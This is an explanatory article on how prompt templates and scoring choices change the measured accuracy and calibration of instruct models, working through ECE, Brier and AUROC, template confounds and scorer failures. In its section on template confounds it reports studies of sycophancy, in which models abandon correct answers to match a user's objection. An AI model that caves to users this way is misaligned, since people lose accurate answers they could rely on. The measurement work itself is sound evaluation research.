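# How prompt phrasing changes the measured accuracy and calibration of instruct models

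## Prompts, accuracy and calibration: the background

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Evaluators place each question inside fixed text, called the prompt template, which may state the task, list the allowed answers or supply the opening words of the reply. Laboratories and software libraries use different templates for the same questions, and switching templates can change a model's accuracy, its confidence in its answers, or both. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both effects by putting the same questions to the same small models under five templates, or variants.

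### From a question to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains this item, with C stored as the right answer:

> Which of these gives off its own light?
> A. the Moon, B. a mirror, C. the Sun, D. a window

Most evaluation software processes a test item in much the same way. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to a widely used open-source program, lists the steps. The program loads the item from the dataset, fills the template with the question and its options, and sends the result to the model. It then cleans up the response, for instance by stripping spaces or searching for a letter, and a scorer compares the outcome with the stored answer. The accuracy is the mean score over all items. Inspect's *Tutorial*, which documents the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, divides the same work into a dataset, a solver that produces an answer and a scorer that grades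 it.

The program can get an answer from the model in two ways. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program can therefore have the model compute the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt, and take the most probable option as the answer. Or it can let the model write text, and the scorer then has to find the answer in it. The letters A to D make this easier because the scorer only has to look for one character, but a strict rule will mark a reply such as "the Sun, of course" wrong because it contains no label.

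Even a simple benchmark leaves room for choice in how to prompt the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the templates that four libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. One template has instructions before the question, including a request for step-by-step reasoning. Another has the question first and a request for a letter at the end, with no mention of reasoning. The default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, ranges from 0 to 1 across the four libraries.

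### Base models, instruct models and the chat template

A base model is a language model that developers have trained on a very large body of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, usually on conversations between a user and an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that an instruct model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The sequence now contains special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin, and the chat template is the rule that inserts them.

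These markers differ even between models built on the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from Mistral-7B but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the model's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message.

A benchmark prompt for an instruct model thus has two layers that interact, the prompt template around the question and the chat template around everything. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, switching on the chat template makes the program present solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation by default, instead of as one block of text. A cue such as "The answer is:" can also go at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which changes the sequence of tokens even though the words are the same.

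### Token confidence and verbal confidence

A model can answer the question about the Sun correctly with near certainty or by a narrow margin, and accuracy does not distinguish the two. Evaluators measure the difference in two main ways.

Token confidence is the probability the model gives to the token for an answer. Suppose that after the prompt the model gives probability 0.70 to C, 0.20 to the other three letters together, and 0.10 to tokens that are not labels, such as "The". Its token confidence in C is 0.70. Some evaluators divide this by the total for the valid letters, a step called label-set normalisation, and get 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Both calculations require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

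To measure verbal confidence, the evaluator asks the model how sure it is and reads the number from the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this in a follow-up request after each answer, once asking for a decimal between 0 and 1 and once for a percentage. Because the method needs only text, it also works on closed models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 15 open and closed models, and the most accurate one did not give the most trustworthy confidence figures. A model may also reply without a number, which leaves the evaluator with an answer but no confidence figure.

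### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

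$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

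$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The terms $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence in that bin. Zero is the best possible value.

Take ten answers. The model gives six of them with confidence 0.9 and gets three right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. It gives the other four with confidence 0.6 and again gets three right, for an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. The bins hold 0.6 and 0.4 of the answers, and

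$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.15=0.30.$$

The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. ECE uses absolute gaps, so the two errors add up. The difference between mean confidence (0.78) and overall accuracy (0.60) is only 0.18 because the signed errors partly cancel.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

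$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier penalty is 0.81 for a wrong answer at 0.9, 0.36 for a wrong answer at 0.6, and 0.01 for a right answer at 0.9. The ten answers above have a Brier score of 0.33. A model that attached 0.5 to every answer would have scored 0.25, which is better. Compared with that model, the three confident errors raised the score by more than the other seven answers lowered it.

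Evaluators use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which neither of the previous two measures isolates. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 1 means it always wins and 0.5 is chance. The example has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3 pairs and lower confidence in 9, and the two tie in 12. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 9/24, or 0.375, which is worse than chance.

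AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's AUROC stays the same if all its confidences are inflated by the same amount, although its calibration may be ruined. A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the example had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero because its accuracy is also 0.6, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

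### How accuracy and calibration come apart

Changing the prompt can produce that last case. If a second template produces the same ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.6, accuracy stays the same and ECE falls from 0.30 to zero.

Real models show milder versions of this effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran six open-weight instruct models, whose parameters anyone can download, with and without the chat template on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The template barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, at 69.1% against 68.8%, but raised its ECE from 0.118 to 0.167. Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.0%, while its ECE barely changed, from 0.240 to 0.242. An evaluator would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of these two models is sensitive to the template, depending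 on whether they looked only at accuracy or only at ECE.

The prompt's opening sentence also differed slightly between the two conditions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the special tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed ECE from the probabilities of all four options, so their values are not comparable with those of the many evaluators who use only the probability of the chosen option.

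ECE can also improve without a model's confidence becoming better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one variable directly causes another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered one Gemma model's verbal ECE on three datasets, but did not consistently improve its AUROC, which measures that ability to distinguish. The prompt had moved the model's stated confidence closer to its average accuracy.

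### History: earlier work on prompt sensitivity

Researchers first measured these effects systematically for accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts that contained solved examples and changed only the formatting, such as the capitals in a word like "Answer", the punctuation after it and the spacing between fields. They sampled ten equivalent formats for each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction training, and a format that suited one model did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under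 a second format about 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of wording rather than formatting. They collected about 5,000 checked paraphrases of task instructions and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of 6.5 million instances. The models' rankings changed with the paraphrase. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo came first among four OpenAI models on one wording of a task and last on another with the same meaning. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically and approaches 0 as the rankings diverge. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks. Differences in performance between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases. Each instruction was tested on only 100 items, so some of the changes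 in rank among closely matched models may be sampling noise.

Most of the models in both studies are now several generations old, and later work disagrees about how much of the instability came from the models themselves. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of it to rigid scoring. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), however, found that a single meaning-preserving change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much.

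### Four changes to one prompt

Karmakar and Chatterjee changed more than punctuation or wording. The table shows their templates for reasoning questions applied to the item about light, with the step-by-step instruction slightly shortened. The question and its four options go between the two columns of text and stay the same.

| Variant | Text before the question | Text after the options |
|---|---|---|
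| Baseline | Answer the following multiple-choice question. | Answer with only the letter of the correct option. Answer: |
| Instruction moved | Choose the correct answer: A, B, C, D. Question: | Correct answer letter: |
| Three solved examples | For each question, choose the correct answer from the options provided. (Three other questions follow, each with its answer.) | Answer: |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Answer the following question. Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line. | Reasoning and answer: |
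| Bare cue | (nothing) | The answer is: |

Under the baseline prompt, the natural reply is the single letter C. The moved version puts the whole instruction and the list of labels before the question, leaving only a short cue next to where the answer goes. The three solved examples, or few-shot examples, show the model the pattern to follow and also add three more answer letters to the prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, changes the reply most. The reply might begin "The Moon only reflects sunlight" and reach C several sentences later, which is why Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed 256 tokens for this variant and 32 for the others. A scorer that checks only the first character of that reply will find the "T" in "The" instead of the answer. The bare cue, which they call implicit framing, doesn't say to choose a letter. Only the lettered options imply it, and "the Sun" completes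 the sentence as well as "C" does.

Each row also differs from the baseline in some way that isn't clear from its name. For example, the few-shot template omits the instruction to answer with only the letter, and the moved instruction is also reworded.

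## Choosing the prompts to compare

Suppose two prompts differ in four ways and a model scores five points higher with one of them. The gap could come from any of the four differences or from several together. To attribute the gap to one difference, an evaluator needs two prompts that differ only in that way.

### The one-change rule

Two prompt variants should differ in only one element of the template, such as the wording or position of an instruction, the presence of examples, or the final cue. Everything else should stay the same, including the chat template, the scorer and the decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each token and how long its reply may be. The model must also answer the same questions under both variants, because two random samples of questions differ in difficulty.

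*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that breaks this rule. The benchmark, SycEval, tests sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up its answer when a user objects. Its developers concluded that objections raised before the model answers cause more caving than objections raised afterwards. But at the two weakest of the four strengths of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer, the kind of accompanying difference that Gupta and colleagues call a template confound. They therefore wrote a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both templates named an answer, models followed the user more often after late objections in three of the five set-ups, a reversal that SycEval's original templates could not have revealed.

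*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) uses a cleaner design. It compares three versions of the opening instruction and keeps the question, the format instruction and the closing cue identical. For multiple-choice questions, the answer was the most probable of the four option letters, so the style of a reply could not affect its score. Across the three wordings, the accuracy of five Qwen3.5 models on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of at most 0.27 points. Rewording the opening line hardly changed accuracy, but this comparison did not test moving the line or leaving it out.

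### The design of the 2026 audit

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 15 open-weight models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. Their main analyses use ten instruct models. The results on scoring and confidence come from five primary models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The other five are added to the comparison of robustness to prompts: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen-2.5-3B and a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The remaining five models are base models, used only in exploratory analyses.

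The audit uses five English datasets. The first three in the table are classification tasks, and Karmakar and Chatterjee count the other two as reasoning tasks.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a passage from a film review | Positive or negative |
| MNLI | Decide how a second sentence relates to a first | It follows, it contradicts the first, or neither |
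| AG News | Sort a news item by topic | World, sports, business, or science and technology |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer a grade-school science question | Usually four lettered options |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a difficult question from one of many academic and professional subjects | Up to ten lettered options |

Each combination of model, dataset and template is a cell of 500 items. Karmakar and Chatterjee drew the items once per dataset and reused them for every model and template, so the comparisons are paired. For any two templates, an evaluator can see which questions a model answers correctly with one but not the other. The five primary models gave 62,500 answers across 125 cells, and all ten instruct models gave 125,000 across 250.

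All runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and the same type of graphics processor and software. For each item, Karmakar and Chatterjee used one call to generate a single token and record the 200 most probable candidates, then computed token confidence from those candidates. Another call produced the answer for scoring, within the limit of 32 or 256 tokens. A follow-up call gave the model eight tokens to state its confidence. The follow-up used the same wording for all five templates, but it came after the prompt and the model's answer, so the text before it still varied.

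Karmakar and Chatterjee do not say whether they put their prompts inside each model's chat template. This choice may affect calibration, and anyone repeating the audit has to guess which option they used.

### Testing the five templates against the rule

The items and the decoding method satisfy the one-change rule, but comparing each reasoning template with the baseline shows that the templates do not.

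| Variant | Intended change | Other differences from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction moved | Instruction before the question | New wording, a list of labels, a "Question:" heading and a new cue |
| Three solved examples | Examples added | New wording, and no request for only the letter |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning requested | Letter on the last line, all instructions before the question, a new cue and a larger token limit |
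| Bare cue | Instructions removed | "The answer is:" in place of "Answer:" |

The first row has the most serious problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee describe this variant as placing the instruction before the question, but the baseline already states the task there and gives the answer format after the question. The variant moves only the format information, and it also changes its form. It replaces the request for only the letter with a list of labels before the question and the cue "Correct answer letter:". The list has four letters on ARC-Challenge and up to ten on MMLU-Pro, so the size of the edit also depends on the dataset. A shift in accuracy could come from the position, the list, the wording or the cue.

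Karmakar and Chatterjee label their baseline "surface paraphrase", but the audit contains no other prompt that differs from it only in wording. One such prompt could have measured the effect of rewording. Without it, that effect cannot be subtracted from the effect of the move.

The second row adds examples and also removes the request for only the letter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Suppose a model scores 70% with the letter request and no examples, 60% with neither, 72% with both, and 71% with examples alone. Comparing the first prompt with the last shows a gain of one point. But adding examples raises accuracy by two points if the prompt includes the letter request and by eleven if it doesn't specify a format.

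Step-by-step reasoning needs a larger token limit than a direct answer, but an evaluator can give every prompt variant the same limit of 256 tokens. A model that writes "C" and stops will use no more tokens than before, but one that keeps writing after its answer will write more, which can change its score if the scorer looks at the end of the reply.

The same length limit can cut off more replies under one prompt than under another. In one test by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B reached the limit in 21% of replies under one template and 38% under another. A truncated reply counted as not giving in to the user, so the imbalance might have produced a false effect. The researchers checked, item by item, whether differences in truncation correlated with differences in giving in, and found no link. Adjusting for truncation changed the estimated difference between the two models only from 6.1 to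 6.3 points. The same item-by-item check would suit any comparison between short and long replies.

Another problem is that the audit's "format change" variant asks for step-by-step reasoning only on the two reasoning datasets. On classification tasks, it changes the instruction about the output format instead. An average over this variant for the primary models therefore combines 15 cells with a new output format and 10 with step-by-step reasoning.

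Karmakar and Chatterjee print only the reasoning templates. For the classification templates, they name files in a code repository but give no address for it, so readers can't tell what the new output format is, or whether the other classification variants have the same extra differences as the reasoning ones.

The audit's broader point holds despite these confounds. Karmakar and Chatterjee present it as an observational study of how evaluation choices affect results, and the templates in real evaluation libraries also differ in several ways at once. The audit can show that a score changes between two of its templates, but not that the feature a variant is named after caused the change.

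### Moving an instruction without rewording it

SycEval's objections end with a request to give just the correct answer, concisely. In their test with free-form answers, Gupta and colleagues moved this request verbatim from the objection to the earlier question and changed nothing else. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the user 5.1 percentage points less often. For Qwen3-4B the difference was only 0.7 points, and an equivalence test confirmed that the effect was within 4.5 points of zero. Because the request was identical in both positions, its wording can't explain the result for Llama.

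Their multiple-choice test was less strict, because the instruction to reply with a single letter was worded slightly differently in the two positions, and the version in the question also ended with "Answer:". Gupta and colleagues argue that wording is an unlikely explanation because the effect had opposite signs in two models given the same prompts. This is suggestive, but two models could also react in opposite ways to a new phrase or an added cue. They label the moved version "same words, earlier turn" in their list of templates, so a difference like this is easy to overlook even in a study of confounds.

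Adding an instruction also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Gupta and colleagues compared a request for a concise answer with a filler sentence of the same length, to within one token, in which the user mentions having looked at the question again that evening. On 38 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, the model abandoned its answer in 59.5% of replies with no addition, 68.2% with the request and 70.0% with the filler. The request seems to raise the abandonment rate by 8.7 points over no addition, but it makes almost no difference compared with the filler. For the two Qwen models in the same test, the filler changed the rate by about one point or less, so a length control that looks unnecessary on one model may be essential on another.

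### Checking that two templates pose the same task

Even a single edit can change a question's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues treat an edit as preserving meaning if the stored answer stays correct and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it, even if the style changes.

They focused their checks on the four riskiest edits, which were typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. Three experts compared 840 pairs of original and edited questions, 35 for each combination of edit and benchmark. For each pair, the experts decided whether the edit had changed or removed anything crucial and, if so, classified the cause. The published figure of 99.8% preserved comes from GPT-5, which followed the same procedure on 2,400 pairs and found five failures. GPT-5 agreed with the human judgements 94% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 89%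 of the time.

The failures involved small but critical words. Splitting "greater than" can alter the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. Romanou and colleagues also used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to compare the original and edited questions. The average similarity was 0.962 out of a maximum of 1. This is a weaker check, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its words unchanged.

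Three annotators rated the paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which could mean that the paraphrases were good or that the annotators had stopped reading carefully. Romanou and colleagues had included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that the annotators still used the lower end of the scale.

These checks concern edits to the question. When the template changes, the greater risk is that the prompt no longer makes the task or the answer format clear. An evaluator can adapt the procedure by showing annotators the complete prompts without the stored answers and asking them what the task is, which answers are allowed and in what form. If annotators describe two prompts differently, the prompts don't pose the same task.

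Having people answer the prompts too would show whether a change affects their responses. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier study of survey questions in which changes that barely affected human responses did affect those of commercial models. Such a result suggests that the difference comes from the model rather than from an altered task.

The bare cue "The answer is:" is enough for multiple-choice questions because the lettered options show what form the stored answer takes. In SST-2, the same cue would follow a line from a film review, and nobody could tell that the evaluator wants "positive" or "negative". *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) argues that such underspecified prompts cause a significant part of the sensitivity that researchers attribute to models. According to this account, a model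 can solve the task internally but fail to produce the expected output, so its score partly reflects how well it guesses what the evaluator wants.

A variant is clearly a different task when the stored answer is no longer the right reply. Farajidizaji and Raina deliberately created such prompts by asking models for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer to a calculation. Their results also show why evaluators can't use scores to detect a changed task. Qwen3.5-2B chose the correct option on 80.3% of ARC-Challenge questions under ordinary instructions, and on 76.6% when told to choose an incorrect one. From these scores alone, the second instruction would look like a harmless rewording. Evaluators have to read the prompts to check that the task is the same, preferably before running them.

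Asking for step-by-step reasoning keeps the stored answer the same but lets the model do more work before answering. It is better reported as the same task under a different procedure than as another wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee similarly calculated the spread in accuracy from only the other four variants.

### A set of templates that changes one element at a time

The set below covers the same four changes as the audit. It uses one fixed instruction, written as S in the table: "Choose the correct option. Write its letter on the last line." The question and its options go between the two columns of text.

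| Template | Before the question | After the options | Compare with | Only difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | S | Response: | | |
| 2. Instruction moved | (nothing) | S Response: | 1 | Position of S |
| 3. Examples | S, three solved questions | Response: | 1 | Three examples |
| 4. Step-by-step | S Think step by step. | Response: | 1 | One sentence |
| 5. No instruction | (nothing) | Response: | 1 | S removed |
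| 6. Bare cue | (nothing) | The answer is: | 5 | Cue |
| 7. Examples only | Three solved questions | Response: | 5 | Three examples |

The instruction asks for the letter on the last line because this suits both a one-letter reply and a long explanation. "Response:" is similarly neutral, whereas "Answer:" encourages the model to skip the reasoning. Template 5 is an intermediate step to the bare cue, so the evaluator can separate the effect of removing the instruction from that of changing the cue. Templates 1, 3, 5 and 7 cover every combination of instruction and examples, so the evaluator can check whether examples matter more when the instruction is missing.

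Template 1's neutral wording doesn't stop a model from explaining its answer. If the model does explain, comparing template 1 with template 4 measures the effect of asking for reasoning, not the effect of reasoning itself. Evaluators can detect this problem by checking reply lengths. Gupta and colleagues did this and found that Llama-3.1-8B's median reply grew from 1 character to 284 when the letter-only instruction moved from the objection to the earlier question. If replies to template 1 are long, an evaluator can add "Do not explain." to a copy of the template and compare the two versions.

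Template 4 also needs a length control, which is a copy of template 1 with a neutral sentence as long as "Think step by step." All the templates should go inside the user's turn of the same chat template, with the same token limit. With 500 questions, the seven templates and this control require 4,000 scored replies for each model on each dataset.

For classification, S has to name the decision, for example whether a review is positive or negative. Templates 5 and 6, which omit the instruction, would then also omit the task. Printing the possible labels below every text, like the options in a multiple-choice question, keeps the task recognisable in all seven templates.

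Before the run, the evaluator can fill each pair of templates with the same question and compare the two prompts with a diff tool. The comparison should use the final input to the model, including the chat markers, because software may add line breaks or split the examples into separate turns. Any difference other than the intended edit is a confound and should be removed.

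## Fixing the scorer before comparing prompts

Two prompts that differ in a single element can still produce replies of different forms, and a scorer may handle one form better than the other. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model really answers correctly, $m$ the share where the scorer misses a right answer, and $f$ the share where it credits a wrong one. Measured accuracy is $a-m+f$, and the measured difference between prompts 1 and 2 is

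$$(a_2-a_1)-(m_2-m_1)+(f_2-f_1).$$

The measured difference in accuracy between two prompts reflects both the model's accuracy and the scorer's mistakes. The mistakes cancel out if they are equally common under both prompts. But if a scorer misses 1% of answers when replies are single letters and 20% when they are paragraphs, switching to a prompt that produces paragraphs will appear to lower accuracy by 19 points, even if the model is just as accurate.

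### Scorers that read the reply

The table shows how three scorers would mark three correct replies to the question about which object gives off its own light, where the stored answer is C.

| Scorer | "C" | "The Moon only reflects sunlight, so the answer is C." | "the Sun, of course" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Regular expression | Right | Right | No answer found |
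| Model as judge | Right | Right | Right |

**First-character match** strips spaces and punctuation, then compares the first remaining character with the stored letter. It fails on almost any reply that begins with a word, and it can also credit a reply by accident, as when the stored letter is B and the reply begins with "Because". *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of accidental matching from an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scorer found matching letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

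A regular expression, or regex, is a search pattern, such as "answer is" followed by a letter from A to D. Its writer must anticipate how models phrase their answers and decide which match counts if there are several. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark whose scorer takes the first option letter in the reply. One model that explained its answers instead of giving just a letter scored 48 points below its peers.

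Even after finding the answer, a scorer can compare it too strictly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 instruct models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, then compared regex scoring with labels from a large language model. Human annotators agreed with those labels 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the regex scored Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too low, which moved it down about 18 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 4B lost no points and rose about six places. Only 0.5 points of Qwen's loss came from replies without a recognisable final answer. The other 23.3 points came from answers that the regex extracted but that did not exactly match the stored answer, as "C. the Sun" does not match "C". Checking only the share of unparsed replies would not have revealed this problem.

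Such errors can change which model scores higher. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Qwen-3-32B scored 85% on MMLU and Gemma-3-27B scored 80% when people marked the answers, but they scored 79% and 80% when a regex was used.

**A model as judge** receives the question, the stored answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right. It can accept "the Sun" without a pattern for it, but not every model is accurate enough. In the comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the regex agreed with the reference labels on 89.0% of ARC-Challenge replies. A Qwen-3 judge with 14 billion parameters agreed on 99.1%, but one with 0.6 billion agreed on only 50.2%. A classifier with 210 million parameters, trained to mark answers, reached 99.4%, so a small model can judge well if it is trained for the task.

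The judge's verdict is also text that a program has to parse. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists the ways parsing fails when the judge should return a whole number. The judge may write "high", give a range such as "7–8", choose a number outside the scale, or reach its length limit before giving a score.

### Scorers that read probabilities

The other two methods use the model's probabilities to guarantee a valid label. **Label comparison** picks the most probable label at one position, usually just after the prompt. **Constrained decoding** lets the model generate text but sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If $V$ is the set of allowed tokens and $P(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability is

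$$P_V(t)=\frac{P(t)}{\sum_{s\in V}P(s)} \quad \text{for } t \text{ in } V.$$

If only the option letters are allowed, constrained decoding is the same calculation as label-set normalisation. When each label is a single token and decoding is greedy, it picks the same letter as label comparison at the same position. Its advantage is that the restriction can begin later, for example after the model has finished reasoning.

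*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting a model to a set of allowed answers cannot lower the probability of the right answer, provided the set includes it and the prompt and reasoning stay fixed. This is because the denominator in the formula is never greater than 1. The proof does not cover restrictions that apply from the first token, which prevent the model from reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models restricted in this way may produce a wrong answer in a valid format.

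The guarantee also doesn't cover format instructions in the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of these instructions separately from that of restricting decoding in six open-weight models. Asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for the decoding restriction. These formats are more elaborate than a single letter, but an evaluator should still avoid adding a format instruction to just one of two prompts to make its replies easier to score, because that changes the prompt being tested.

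### Reading the wrong position or the wrong token

A scorer that reads probabilities returns a label even when the model is about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Scoring the Wrong Question* with a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, followed by a request to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, using only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about $5\times10^{-12}$. Rescaling those five probabilities still produced a forecast that looked normal. When allowed to write freely, the model answered "A" and gave its forecast, 50, on the next line.

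Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the labels' first tokens before rescaling them. This sum, which they call the option mass, can be computed without an answer key. If its median across questions is below 0.5, the model will probably begin with something other than a label on at least half of them. A low option mass is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the scoring has failed. In another test, the prompt asked whether a proposed answer was true, and the model assigned almost no probability to "True" or "False". Comparing those two probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones on a trivia benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.860.

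The warning matters for two of the four prompt changes. When the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, the first token is likely to be a word such as "The", so the label probabilities at that point show the model's preference before it has reasoned. After the bare cue "The answer is:", the model may continue with either the text of an option or its letter. Supplying the opening words of the reply can put the scored position where a label belongs, but this also changes the prompt.

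Labels can also share their first token. Guo and colleagues found that, on seven models, adding a space before each of five numerical ratings made all five begin with the same space token. The option mass was then high on Qwen3-4B (0.994), but the first token could not distinguish the ratings.

A single space can affect ordinary multiple-choice scores too. For many models, "C" and " C" (with a leading space) are different tokens. The scorer can look for the token with the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", but it has to look for the bare letter if the prompt already includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Including the space in the answer token raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, usually by less than three points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The largest gain was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on another benchmark.

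The size of this effect depends on the prompt, as results for Llama 3.1 8B show.

| Prompt | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.5 |
| Five solved examples | 63.9% | 65.8% | 1.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.6% | 70.1% | 0.5 |

An evaluator who read the bare letter would conclude that reasoning raised accuracy by 8.2 points, while one who read the other token would find a gain of 6.2 points. The scoring error varies across the three prompts even though the scoring code is the same.

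Switching from generated text to probabilities does not fix the scorer for every model. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues measured Gemma-4's accuracy at 45.7% with a regex and 86.6% with label probabilities. Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 59.2% with the same switch, so which model ranked higher depended on the scorer.

### The ARC-Challenge collapse

The 2026 audit has a clear example of a scorer that works with some prompts and fails with another. On ARC-Challenge, the five primary models had a mean accuracy of 0.796 over the four prompts that did not ask for reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, the mean fell to 0.142. All five models scored below 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options. Every model's confidence interval for the drop excluded zero, so sampling error could not explain it.

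Karmakar and Chatterjee traced the collapse to their scorer, which accepted a reply only if the reply or its last non-empty line began with the stored letter. The prompt asked for the letter on the last line, but the models usually ended with a sentence containing it. A last line such as "The correct answer is C" begins with T, so the scorer marked it wrong.

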